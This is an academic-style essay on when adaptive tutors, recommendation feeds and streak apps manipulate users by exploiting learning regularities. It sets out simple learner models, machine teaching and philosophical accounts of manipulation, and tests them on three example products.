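# Exploiting Learning Biases or Working With Them: Manipulation in AI Tutoring and Recommendation

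## How people learn and how tutors and feeds model it

An adaptive tutor is a program that picks a student's next exercise from a running estimate of what the student knows. A recommender system picks the next post, song or video from a running estimate of what its user likes. People tend to see such close study as attentive in a tutor but sinister in a recommender. Both kinds of software rely on the fact that experience changes people's beliefs, preferences and habits in partly predictable ways, which lets designers plan for some of those changes. Philosophers and lawmakers disagree about when such planning counts as manipulation. One prominent answer is that manipulators exploit a vulnerability, a feature of people or their situation that lets others influence them against their interests or reasons. Judging whether predictable learning is such a vulnerability requires knowing what its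 patterns are and how software uses them.

A learning regularity is any predictable pattern in how experience changes a person. It is a learning bias only when it departs from some standard of good learning. Anyone who calls a regularity a bias needs to say which standard they mean, because a pattern that fails one standard can meet another.

### Four regularities

People give extra weight to the first and last items in a sequence, which psychologists call primacy and recency effects. When Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues had people taste two to five wines in sequence and name the best, the first wine had a large advantage, and in the longer sequences knowledgeable tasters also tended to favour the last. Bhui (2022), in *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*, lists similar findings from the Eurovision Song Contest and figure skating. The usual explanation is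 that people have more time to rehearse early items and that late ones are still fresh in memory. Bhui tested this with sequences of five abstract images. A distracting task between the images cut the share of people choosing the first from 25% to 21%, and a distracting task after the last image cut that image's share by the same amount. Both shifts were small but consistent with the explanation.

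Confirmation bias is the tendency to learn more from evidence that supports what one already believes or has chosen. For example, someone who has just bought a car takes in the good reviews and dismisses the bad ones.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, as when a new fridge's hum seems loud for a week and then seems to go quiet. The standard definition, which the review *Habituation to pain* repeats, excludes sensory and muscle fatigue, so the change has to lie in how the nervous system treats the signal. After a long enough pause, the response can return in full. This recovery is a hallmark of habituation, and *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* (2025) reproduces it in a mathematical model.

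Reward sensitivity is how strongly rewards, and their timing, change later behaviour. A child will probably clear the table again if her parent praises her as soon as she does it, but praise a week later has much less effect. This is roughly the psychologist Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, which Dan and Loewenstein (2019) take as their starting point in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. Rewards also lose some of their effect with repetition, which is called habituation. According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, delivering a reward more often can make an animal work for it at a lower rate, whereas older theory predicts a higher one.

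### The simplest learner model

A learner model is a system's estimate of a person's present state and of how the next experience will change it. The simplest one in wide use is a single line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is how good the person expects something to be, say lunch at a certain café, and r is how good it turned out to be this time. The difference r − V is the surprise. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the surprise that is added to V to get the new expectation. Psychologists call this update the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and it is also the core of Q-learning, a standard method for training software by reward.

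Suppose α is 0.3, V starts at 0, a good lunch counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. Four visits, two good and two bad, give:

| Order of lunches | V after 1st | V after 2nd | V after 3rd | V after 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The two rows contain the same evidence and differ only in its order, but the second person's final estimate of the café is twice as high. More recent lunches count more, with the latest given a weight of 0.30 in the final estimate, the one before it 0.21, then 0.15, then 0.10.

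Whether the rule's extra weight on recent visits is a bias depends on whether the café changes. If it never changes, the best estimate is the plain average, 0.5 in either order, and the rule gives recent visits too much weight. A learner could get the average by shrinking α to 1/n on the nth visit, so that later surprises change the estimate less. But if the café hired a new cook after the second visit, the plain average is the wrong standard and recent lunches should count for more.

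Confirmation bias can be modeled with one change, a larger learning rate (α) for outcomes that confirm the person's choice than for outcomes that contradict it. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, found this pattern by having people choose repeatedly between two options. In the second experiment, participants saw what they had won and also what the other option would have paid. They learned more from good surprises than from bad ones about the option they had picked, and the reverse for the other option. A model with two learning rates, one for confirming outcomes and one for the rest, explained the choices better than a model with four. Each experiment had only twenty participants, though the difference was large. The pattern counts as a bias by the standard that people should learn equally from good and bad surprises.

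For example, suppose α is 0.3 for confirming outcomes and 0.1 for the others, and two cafés are each good half the time. A person eats at the first and hears about the second from a colleague. Their expectation V for the first café settles where gains balance losses, at 0.3(1 − V) = 0.1V, which gives V = 0.75. For the second café, the rates are reversed and V settles at 0.25. The person ends up rating the first café three times as highly as the second, although the two are equally good, and more evidence of the same kind will not close the gap.

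Primacy is harder to explain, because the rule gives the latest outcome more weight than the first. It can arise because people choose what to sample next. Suppose someone tries each café once and has a bad lunch at A and a good one at B, so the estimates are now 0 for A and 0.3 for B. If they always go where the estimate is higher, they will never eat at A again. Bad lunches can push B's estimate towards zero but never all the way there, and A's estimate can't change without new lunches at A. Researchers call this the hot stove effect. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* finds it strongest when α is large or when people stick closely to the current favourite. Real people do sometimes try the other option, which weakens the effect without removing it.

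The human data only partly fit this account. Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein (2013), in *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, analysed an experiment in which 200 students chose between a safe button and a risky one of about equal average value, in blocks of 100 trials. When the first risky press paid well, students chose the risky button on 47% of later trials, compared with 31% when it paid badly. The difference was still measurable on the hundredth trial. When they fitted the plain rule to the students' choices and simulated it, the early difference vanished by the thirteenth trial, so sampling alone does not explain how long first impressions last. They could reproduce the human pattern only by assuming that the first outcome sets V outright and later outcomes adjust it slightly.

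*How first impressions can trap us into making suboptimal decisions* (Dolan, 2024) reports work by Chris Harris and colleagues in which participants saw one bag of coloured balls more often than another and came to prefer it. They kept drawing from it over 83 free choices, although it won 75% of the time and the neglected bag won 80%. When the gap was wider, 67% against 80%, participants did find the better bag, but slowly. *The road not taken* (2026) summarises an earlier study from the same group, which found that such biases fade where most draws lose and persist where most draws win. Someone who is doing well has little reason to look elsewhere, and the same is plausibly true of a person scrolling through a feed that is mostly enjoyable.

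In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) offered only one option on half of the trials, so that participants could not avoid any option entirely. Two experiments with 382 students varied whether a risky option's odds were good early and bad later or the reverse. By the end of the session, the early odds had no detectable effect. A third experiment found that the range of payoffs people saw first had a lasting effect, mainly for low-paying options. On the overall measure, only the planned comparisons were statistically significant.

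Recency also has exceptions. *First impressions or good endings?* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024) reports nine studies in which people received boxes of objects with equal total value and the valuable items clustered at the start, middle or end. Asked soon afterwards, people preferred the boxes with the valuable items at the start, and after a night's delay they liked all the clustered boxes equally. A designer who relied on recency would have put the valuable items at the end, which people did not favor at either time.

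The update rule does not capture habituation. With a steady reward of 1, the surprises shrink (1, then 0.7, then 0.49) and V levels off at its highest value. To model boredom, a modeller has to make r itself fade with repetition and recover with rest.

### Planning what someone will experience next

Once a system has a learner model, however rough, it can do more than predict. It can work out which experience to deliver now, given how that experience will change the person who meets the next one. In general form, with x for the person's state, a for the experience the system picks, and f for the learner model:

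choose a₁, a₂, a₃, … to make the objective as large as possible, where xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ)

The objective is the quantity the designers built the system to increase, and it can be the only part of the formula that differs between a tutor and a feed. A tutor's objective might be the score on a test next month, while a feed's is often engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, viewing time and return visits.

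In the café example, two good and two bad lunches can come in six sequences, which leave V between 0.25 and 0.51. A rival of the café would pick 1, 1, 0, 0. The owner, who wants the place to look as good as possible, would pick 0, 0, 1, 1. An honest guide who wants the visitor to believe the true value, 0.5, would also pick 0, 0, 1, 1, because its result of 0.51 is the closest any sequence gets. The owner and the guide choose the same sequence and rely on the same bias toward recent events, so an observer who saw only the schedule could not tell them apart.

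Computer scientists study the general version as machine teaching, which means finding the examples that will lead a learner to a chosen belief when its way of learning is known. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) formulates this as minimising the distance between the learner's final state and the teacher's target, plus a penalty for teaching effort. In one of its examples, a geologist picks rock samples so that students learn to classify rocks. In another, an attacker sends specially designed emails to a spam filter that keeps learning, until the filter lets certain spam through. Mathematically, the attacker is a teacher and the filter is a student. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) had already discussed both uses, lesson design and deliberate misteaching. The 2018 overview distinguishes them on a scale from "angelic"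 to "adversarial", which describes the teacher's intention and is separate from the optimisation.

Honesty does not separate working with a learner's biases from exploiting them, because a teacher can sometimes use a false example to correct for a bias. In machine teaching, some learners are cautious and shrink every estimate towards zero. If such a learner sees one accurate data point on a line of slope 1, then with a typical amount of caution it concludes that the slope is 0.5. To teach it the correct slope with a single example at the same position, the teacher has to report a value of 2 instead of the true value of 1. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher who is free to do this a "lying teacher", and note that the practice may raise ethical questions in education.

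Planning can also mean teaching the wrong thing for a while. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set up a simulated dog on a row of four tiles with its home at the right-hand end. The task is to teach it, by reward and punishment, to head home from every tile. But the dog starts next to its home, and if it goes straight there it never visits the other tiles and never learns what to do on them. The best teacher, who can see the dog's current values and knows its update rule, therefore begins by driving the dog away from home, which would look like sabotage to anyone who saw only those first few steps. The teacher reverses the lesson only when the dog reaches the far end. The whole course takes about 11 steps on average.

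Zhu and colleagues observe that most machine-teaching work assumes a student who does not expect to be taught and who treats the examples as if they had arrived by chance. An attack on a spam filter works because the filter treats the attacker's examples this way. Human students usually know they are being taught, and developmental psychologists have found many cases in which children learn differently when they think an adult is teaching.

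On the recommender side, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, describe a user's tastes as a list of numbers π and each piece of content as a list of numbers v on the same scales. For mere exposure, the tendency to like what has become familiar, they write

π ← π + γ(v − π)

which is the café rule again with tastes in place of expectations. Each item pulls the user a fraction γ of the way towards itself, whether or not the user liked it. Curmei and colleagues then simulated a recommender that favours items lying in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. It scored higher on both engagement and variety than the standard method, which is the best possible trade-off when tastes stand still. The gain came from moving the user, an outcome they call arguably undesirable, and neither metric registers it as a problem. This was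 a simulation with invented users, so it shows what such an objective would reward and says nothing about how far real feeds move real people.

Working systems are cruder than all this suggests. Pelánek, who helped build a learning platform used by more than 15% of Czech schools, describes in *Adaptive Learning is Hard* (2024) three parts that every adaptive tutor needs: a model of the student, a model of the subject, and a strategy for using both to choose the next exercise. The strategy is often a set of hand-made rules whose settings the designers must choose without a clear objective to optimise. The student model can also be ambiguous, since "skill 0.8" may mean an 80% chance that a student can add fractions or that the student knows 80% of the vegetable words. Feed designers have less trouble with this because minutes of use are unambiguous, at least as a number.

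### Three cases

Three simple products give the competing views of manipulation something to be tested on.

Case A is a flashcard tutor for vocabulary. For each word, it estimates the chance that the student still remembers it, which decays over time, and schedules the next review for just before the student would forget it. Zhu and colleagues describe this kind of scheduling as an optimal control problem in which the control is the timing of reviews. The objective is later recall, which the student asked for, though perhaps without knowing how the tutor times the cards.

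Case B is a feed that orders posts to prolong use. It builds its learner model from the user's clicks and watch time. A strong first post uses primacy, changing the topic before the user gets bored avoids habituation, and posts that agree with the user's opinions draw on confirmation bias. Spreading good posts among dull ones uses reward sensitivity. Nobody has to design these tactics individually, because a system that tries many orderings and keeps whatever lengthens the session could find them on its own. The user will be glad of some of the time they spend on the feed.

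Case C is a language app with streaks and timed reminders. A streak counts consecutive days of practice and drops to zero after a missed day, so the reward for today's lesson grows with the length of the streak. The app spaces its reminders because people stop noticing a message that comes too often and notice it again after a gap. Its objective is to get users to return daily, which helps both people who want to learn Spanish and the company that sells them subscriptions. These interests usually coincide, but they may not when a tired user opens the app for the easiest available lesson just to save a 200-day streak.

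Using a predictable feature of learning isn't enough to make an influence manipulative. If it were, the flashcard tutor would be as manipulative as the feed, and so would every schoolteacher who saves a memorable example for the end of the lesson. All three products use the same regularities, so if one of them is manipulative, something else must make it so.

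## The view that manipulation is hidden exploitation of vulnerabilities

Secrecy might be one thing that sets a recommendation feed apart from a good schoolteacher. Suppose a salesman senses that a customer is afraid of looking poor, and he mentions in passing that most of her neighbours bought the larger model. Most people would call this manipulation, even though he tells no lie and makes no threat, because he exploits her fear without letting her see what he is doing.

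Joel Rudinow's 1978 analysis of manipulation, one of the earliest in philosophy, gave weaknesses a central place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Rudinow began with three ways to attempt manipulation: deceiving people, pressuring them, or playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will supposedly leave the target unable to resist, which left deception and playing on a supposed weakness. Because the weakness need only be supposed, a salesman who tries to play on a customer's concern for what her neighbours think has tried to manipulate her even if she doesn't care what they think.

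*Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) applies the idea to online business. In 1999, Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar had used the term "market manipulation" for the way firms take advantage of consumers' mental limitations, as when a shop charges $9.99 because people read it as closer to $9 than to $10. Calo sums this up as "nudging for profit". A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or changing their cost much. The $9.99 price works on everyone alike, but an online firm can study each customer individually, and Calo expects such firms to discover each person's limits and even trigger them. In one of his examples, someone who is trying not to snack gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when he is least likely to resist. Firms also have a competitive reason to exploit their customers' biases, since a firm that doesn't can lose business to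 those that do.

### What the definition requires

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give the most influential version of this view in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. They defend this definition at greater length in *Online Manipulation* (2019).

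Covertness is the most important part of this view. An influence is covert when people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion both happen in the open. A car dealer who wants her sales team to work late can argue that summer evenings bring more commissions, offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire anyone who leaves. Her staff may hate the threat, but they know about it and can take it into account. They could not do that if she got them to stay without their realising why. Susser and colleagues describe the difference as one between feeling used, when coerced, and feeling played, when manipulated.

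Susser and colleagues test the idea on someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, friends who don't want to feel like the only drunks parade fine martinis in front of her. In another, friends who want her sober know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count only the articles as manipulation, because she can recognize the temptation and weigh it but doesn't know that her friends posted the articles to influence her. It makes no difference to them that her decision is the better one, even by her own standards.

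The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can say precisely what must stay hidden. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet, for example, works partly through fear and disgust. Must the government explain that to smokers to avoid manipulating them? Susser and colleagues reply that people get by on reliable assumptions, and that it is enough that a smoker can guess roughly why the picture is there and how it works. The influence would be hidden if alcohol companies had paid officials to print the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking. An influence is hidden, then, when it violates an assumption that people can usually rely on. By this standard, the flashcard tutor in case A does not hide its influence just because hardly any student knows the formula behind the review schedule. A student only has to be right in assuming that the cards are timed to help her remember.

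The definition also requires intention. The weather influences people's moods without their noticing, but nobody feels manipulated by it. People do assume that no one is secretly arranging their whole lives, as a production crew does to one man in *The Truman Show*, and Susser and colleagues think people ought to be able to assume this.

This requirement is hard to apply to feeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out content, layouts and notifications and keeps whatever increases use of a platform. It could end up using tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them, even though no designer did. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt treat manipulation by engagement-maximising systems as emergent, closer to collective action than to any one person's plan.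 In support of the requirement, *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk 2022) repeats the philosopher Marcia Baron's observation that it sounds strange to apologise for manipulating someone without meaning to or realising it.

Susser and colleagues offer a partial answer. They prefer to judge "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company can run such a strategy without choosing any individual tactic. But they also say that investigators should look for an attempt to conceal, and a company that merely leaves its algorithm running may not have tried to conceal anything.

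Targeting and exploitation matter less than the short definition suggests. In the longer article, only hiddenness is strictly necessary for manipulation. Exploiting a vulnerability is the usual way to make a hidden influence work, and targeting makes manipulation worse because a tactic fitted to one person is more likely to succeed. The calorie articles support this, since they were accurate and appealed to a concern the drinker already had, which makes it hard to name a weakness they exploited.

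Susser and colleagues' judgments about real companies show how much depends on hiddenness. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Susser and colleagues write that aiming advertisements at those moments would be manipulative beyond doubt, though Facebook denies having done it. They also say the ride-hailing company Uber was manipulative when it showed drivers maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand. But they don't consider it manipulative that Uber told drivers who tried to log off that they were, for example, $10 short of earning $330. The message exploits people's preoccupation with goals, but drivers can see this happening. Susser and colleagues would worry if the app secretly timed such messages to a driver's unpaid bills.

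### Correcting a weakness or exploiting it

Susser and colleagues judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits vulnerabilities or tries to correct them. A nutrition label is open and encourages shoppers to slow down and think. They think placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it works outside diners' awareness and relies on their habit of reaching for what is nearest. They add that it might still be justified if it does enough good.

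The two parts of the test can come apart, and it helps to line up their examples:

| Influence | Hidden? | Treatment of the weakness | Verdict of Susser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition label | No | Corrects it | Not manipulative |
| Healthy food at eye level | Yes | Exploits it | Plausibly manipulative |
| Uber's message about an earnings goal | No | Exploits it | Not manipulative |
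| Friends' articles about calories | Yes | No clear weakness involved | Manipulative |

In all four rows, the verdict follows the "Hidden?" column. Knowing whether an influence exploits or corrects a weakness never changes the result.

The flashcard tutor is a hard case for that part of the test. Its review schedule relies on a student forgetting words at a predictable rate. The tutor doesn't lead her to act against her own purposes, so "exploits" seems wrong. But it doesn't rectify anything either, at least not in the way a nutrition label does. She will forget next week's words about as fast as she forgot this week's, and she may not understand her memory any better.

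The test needs a third category for tools that work with a weakness on behalf of the person who has it. If a good result counts as a correction, then the tutor corrects forgetting, since the student ends up knowing the words. But the cafeteria then corrects bad eating, since the diner ends up with a salad, so the cafeteria passes the test too. If only a change in the underlying tendency counts, then the tutor corrects nothing, and neither do glasses, alarm clocks or shopping lists.

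A tutor could also explain how spacing works and let the student plan her own reviews, which would be closer to what Susser and colleagues mean by rectifying. Some students would like that, but many would rather have the tutor plan the reviews, and it is hard to see how their preference for convenience could make the tutor manipulative.

### What counts as a vulnerability

People use "vulnerability" for at least three different things, and the choice among them decides how many teachers the view accuses.

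"Vulnerability" can mean a tendency to err that everyone shares. Susser and colleagues describe common cognitive biases as predictable and therefore easy for manipulators to exploit. Learning biases could count too. A teacher who returns to fractions after two weeks because the class will have half forgotten them is using such a tendency, and her pupils probably don't know it. If using a shared tendency unnoticed is enough for manipulation, every competent teacher manipulates, and teachers who understand memory better do it more.

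In a narrower sense, vulnerabilities are weaknesses that some people have and others don't. Susser and colleagues call these contingent vulnerabilities and focus on them. Some come from a person's place in society, such as poverty or discrimination, and others from personal history, habits or temperament. They think online manipulation differs from older advertising mainly because it can target these vulnerabilities, while a billboard has to rely on weaknesses that nearly everyone shares.

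On this reading, a lecturer who gives the same talk to three hundred students isn't manipulating them. A tutor who notices that one boy gives up after two wrong answers, and then gives him an easy question, is more suspect because she has found a personal weakness and acted on it without telling him. Yet most parents would hope she'd do this. Adaptive software does the same for every student, so by this measure it is more suspect than a textbook. Jongepier and Klenk argue that personalisation is not wrong in itself, and that it can aggravate manipulation but isn't needed for it. A record shop assistant who knows a customer's taste gives better advice, and propaganda has often moved whole populations without any tailoring.

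Vulnerability can also lie in a relationship. Legal scholars including Natali Helberger and Marijn Sax use the term "digital vulnerability" for the position of people who depend on whoever designs the environment they act in. Calo similarly predicts dramatic asymmetries of information and control between firms and consumers. A firm can see how thousands of people used the last version of a page and change the next one, while a customer sees only one version and has to use it as it is.

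One of Rudinow's examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits this meaning better than it fits the idea of weakness. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in on those grounds. The man gets his way by using the rules she works under, not through any fault in her judgement. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) took this kind of manoeuvring, which leaves a person with very few options, to be the core of Rudinow's view.

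Pupils depend on teachers in this way. The teacher sets the order of topics, the pace, the marks and the seating, and a seven-year-old can't go elsewhere. So every teacher has the power to manipulate pupils, but may not use it. In an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor manipulates a patient into taking a drug he is not convinced he needs by making clear that she will be upset if he refuses. A teacher could get a pupil to read a book in the same way. An investigator can look for manipulation where people are dependent, but still has to find out what the teacher, the doctor or the company did.

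### What counts as exploiting one

In the weakest sense of the word, to exploit something is just to use it, as a sailor exploits the wind. In this sense the flashcard tutor exploits forgetting, and the view implies that everybody is a manipulator.

In a stronger sense, exploiting a vulnerability means using it for one's own gain. Martin, in *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice*, builds this into her account of targeted manipulation, in which a marketer covertly uses a particular person's vulnerabilities to steer decisions towards the marketer's interests. Her examples of what data firms look for are financial distress, a health crisis and addiction. But gain can't make influence exploitative by itself, because then every salaried teacher and every flashcard company that sells subscriptions would be exploiting learners.

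It matters whose goal directs the use, which becomes clear when the two goals conflict. The café owner and the honest guide from earlier chose the same order of lunches, but if that order had made the food seem better than it was, only the guide would have changed it. The same test applies to a tutor when a student has learned her words and would be better off closing the app. If the tutor tells her that she is done for the day, the goal of earning money doesn't direct how it uses her forgetting, but it might if the tutor finds her something else to tap on.

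In the strongest sense, exploiting a vulnerability means using it against the person. This fits the doughnut shop, but requiring it would exclude too many cases of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The friend acts for her benefit and may be right to do it, though it would have been better to find another way. Harm also doesn't distinguish manipulation from coercion, since, as Jongepier and Klenk point out, coercion usually goes against people's interests too.

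In its most useful sense, exploiting a vulnerability means using it for one's own ends, rather than correcting it or using it for the person's ends. This sense lies between gain and harm. It allows for manipulators who want something other than money, and for victims who end up better off. But it doesn't clearly settle cases where the two people's ends overlap. For example, the friends who posted the calorie articles wanted her to stay sober, and on reflection she wanted that too.

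### Guilt trips and nagging

People ordinarily call it manipulative when a teenager nags for a new phone, classmates tease a boy until he smokes, or a mother sighs that she'll just spend Christmas alone. None of these people hides anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as a serious obstacle to the view that manipulation must be covert.

Susser and colleagues answer that if the target knows about the pressure and really cannot resist it, she is being coerced. If she can resist it but doesn't, she has acted on bad reasons, but the decision was still hers, as it is for someone who struggles openly with temptation and loses. In the shorter paper, they add that many open guilt trips are probably failed attempts at hidden ones, and that someone who keeps trying can fairly be called manipulative even when the attempts fail.

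Neither answer handles nagging well. A parent who gives in to a teenager's fortieth request had acceptable alternatives, so the teenager didn't coerce her. The fortieth request gave her no new reason to agree, except the prospect of more requests. One could count relief from nagging as an incentive and classify nagging as persuasion, but Susser and colleagues present persuasion as the model of respectful influence, and nagging seems not to fit that model. Nagging isn't a failed attempt at secrecy either, since the teenager never tried to hide anything.

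Some philosophers say that the motive must be hidden, rather than the influence. That fits Iago, the villain of *Othello*, who poses as a friend, but the teenager's motive is as plain as her method. Jongepier and Klenk raise a related difficulty, which is that people complain about ads that are obviously trying to manipulate them. These people don't seem to be confused about the word "manipulate", as they would be if manipulation were hidden by definition.

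They also suggest repairing the definition by noting that people may know in a calm moment that Facebook is trying to influence them, but lose sight of it while absorbed in the feed. Jongepier and Klenk seem to know this problem themselves. In the introduction to their book, they report that one of them has installed screen-time warnings and happily clicks to ignore them, while the other deleted email from their phone but keeps logging in through the browser. The repair would make the definition cover many feeds again. But people also lose sight of an author's technique while absorbed in a good thriller, and few would say the author has manipulated them in an objectionable way.

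We should probably accept that some manipulation is open. Being hidden would then be one thing that can make an influence manipulative, and a common one, because people can't defend themselves against what they don't notice.

### Whether manipulated people lose their autonomy

Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy, by which they mean a person's capacity to make her own choices, for reasons she can endorse as her own. Someone who is secretly steered may be pursuing an end she never chose.

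In *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) deny that manipulation always undermines autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps users free themselves from social convention by reminding them of their goals and pointing out where other people's expectations may have shaped them. Cordula uses it avidly. She drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon and, on reflection, approves of all these changes. Klenk and Hancock judge that she is fully autonomous by the leading philosophical theories, but that the app has still manipulated her.

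Defenders of the covertness view can reject the example. Breakthrough openly does what Cordula installed it to do, so by their definition nobody has manipulated her, even if what happened with the friends is sad. Klenk and Hancock also have an argument that relies less on intuitions about the case. For any choice that someone endorses, we can ask how she came to endorse it, then how she came to hold the standards she used, and so on. A theory of autonomy that ordinary people can satisfy has to end this series of questions somewhere, and manipulation can enter just beyond that point.

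They conclude that researchers who want to show that online technology undermines autonomy must test that claim, and they propose studying the experiences that lead people to feel their autonomy is compromised. The demand is fair, because calling a feed manipulative doesn't establish what it has done to its users. But their proposal will work better for streaks and nagging than for covert influence, because people can't report feeling steered by something they haven't noticed. A study of hidden tactics would have to reveal them to participants before asking whether they felt their autonomy was compromised.

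### Manipulation without a sharp boundary

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, suspects that it is a mistake to search for a definition of manipulation. Cohen describes a man who, on an ordinary morning, sets his alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry himself out of bed. He tells his daughter, who refuses to take off her pyjamas, that dressing faster than he does will prove she is grown up. He then smiles at his grouchy landlord on the stairs. Cohen calls all three acts manipulation, and doubts that one definition could cover them as well as charm offensives, leading questions and elaborate plots.

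The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Cohen's account of manipulation, which offers a cluster of features instead of a definition. An influence is more manipulative the more it exploits the target's psychological vulnerabilities, the less transparent it is, the more it works by getting into the target's head, the more unwanted its effects are, and the further it departs from what people would expect in the situation. The influencer's intention also matters. No feature is necessary, and cases range from clearly manipulative to clearly innocent with no line between them. Cohen unites the features with the metaphor of "mechanification", in which the influencer operates the other person like a machine.

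The metaphor fits learner models closely. The café rule represents a person as a mechanism with one dial, and the flashcard tutor sets its schedule using a similar model. If only treating people as mechanisms mattered, the tutor would be as bad as the feed. On Cohen's account, other features matter too, and they come in degrees. The tutor's effects are wanted, and it works roughly as students expect. The account can also accommodate nagging, which is transparent but unwelcome.

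On this view, "manipulative" loses much of its force as an accusation. Cohen holds that manipulation is not even typically bad, since so much of it eases ordinary social life, and in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025) he rejects the claim that it always shows disrespect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people usually call something manipulation partly to criticise it. Jongepier and Klenk note that, on views like this, no single moral reason can count against all manipulation, because no single feature is common to all of it. Anyone who objects to a recommendation feed would have to say which of its features is the problem, which seems a reasonable requirement anyway.

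### Verdicts on the three cases

The rows below apply the different meanings to the three products.

| Reading | A: flashcard tutor | B: feed | C: streak app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability as a shared tendency | Forgetting | Primacy, confirmation bias, reward sensitivity | Reward sensitivity, habituation to messages |
| Vulnerability as a personal weakness | The words this student keeps losing | The topics this user can't leave alone | This user's dread of losing a long streak |
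| Vulnerability as dependence | The tutor sets the timing of every card | The feed decides what appears at all | The company writes the rules of the streak |
| Exploits, if any use counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exploits, if it must serve the designer's own end | No | Yes | Where returning daily no longer serves learning |
| Exploits, if it must go against the person | No | For time the user would rather have back | On evenings when only the streak is at stake |
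| Manipulative, if it must be hidden | No | Depends on what users know | Streak no, reminder timing perhaps |
| Place in Cohen's cluster | Near clear innocence | Near clear manipulation | In between |

All three products can use a vulnerability, whichever meaning of the word one picks, so vulnerability doesn't distinguish them. The tutor differs from the feed in whose ends it serves. Case A, the tutor, depends on the company behaving as students assume. If the company began timing cards to show more advertisements, the tutor would resemble the alcohol lobby's cigarette warnings and fail on both counts.

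The streak resembles Uber's message about the last $10. Everyone can see the number and knows what it is for, so Susser and colleagues would presumably not call it manipulative. Someone who thinks that nagging is manipulative has no reason to excuse an app that nags its users at nine every evening.

Case B is the hardest for the covertness view. If a rough understanding is enough, as it was for cigarette warnings, then a user who knows that the feed is designed to keep her there is not manipulated, while her neighbour, who thinks it simply shows the latest posts, is manipulated by the same software. The company could fix this with a notice, without reordering any posts. But in the Facebook case, Susser and colleagues required more than a rough understanding, objecting that few teenagers would know why they were seeing that particular advertisement at that moment. By that standard, nearly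 every user of a personalised feed lacks the required understanding, and so does the student looking at her next flashcard.

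## The view that manipulation causes mistakes or ignores people's reasons

A feed's effect on a user's judgement may matter more than how well she understands the feed. According to an old story, B. F. Skinner's psychology students agreed to pay attention to him only when he took a step towards the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway. In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle counts this as manipulation. But he calls it therapy when a psychologist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match what the patient believes he has reason to do.

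The students and the therapist both rely on reward sensitivity, but the therapist brings the patient's desires closer to the patient's own judgement, while the students gave Skinner an urge that his judgement didn't support. Several philosophers base their accounts of manipulation on this difference. They ask how an influence affects a person's response to reasons. A reason is anything that counts in favour of believing, feeling or doing something, as rain counts in favour of taking an umbrella.

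### Falling short of a norm

In 1996, Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion when it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short when someone dwells on something that hardly bears on her choice. The norms are the ones the manipulator accepts, so a man who sincerely believes in his miracle cure misleads his customers without manipulating them. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) calls Noggle's account the most significant attempt so far to clarify the concept.

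The definition doesn't require secrecy, so it covers open guilt trips. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes a father who thinks his daughter's holiday in Brazil is too expensive. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels guilty and cancels. In a second case, the daughter has embezzled money from her employer, and her father's reproaches make her feel guilty enough to return it. He manipulates her only in the first case, because he thinks her guilt is excessive there but not in the second.

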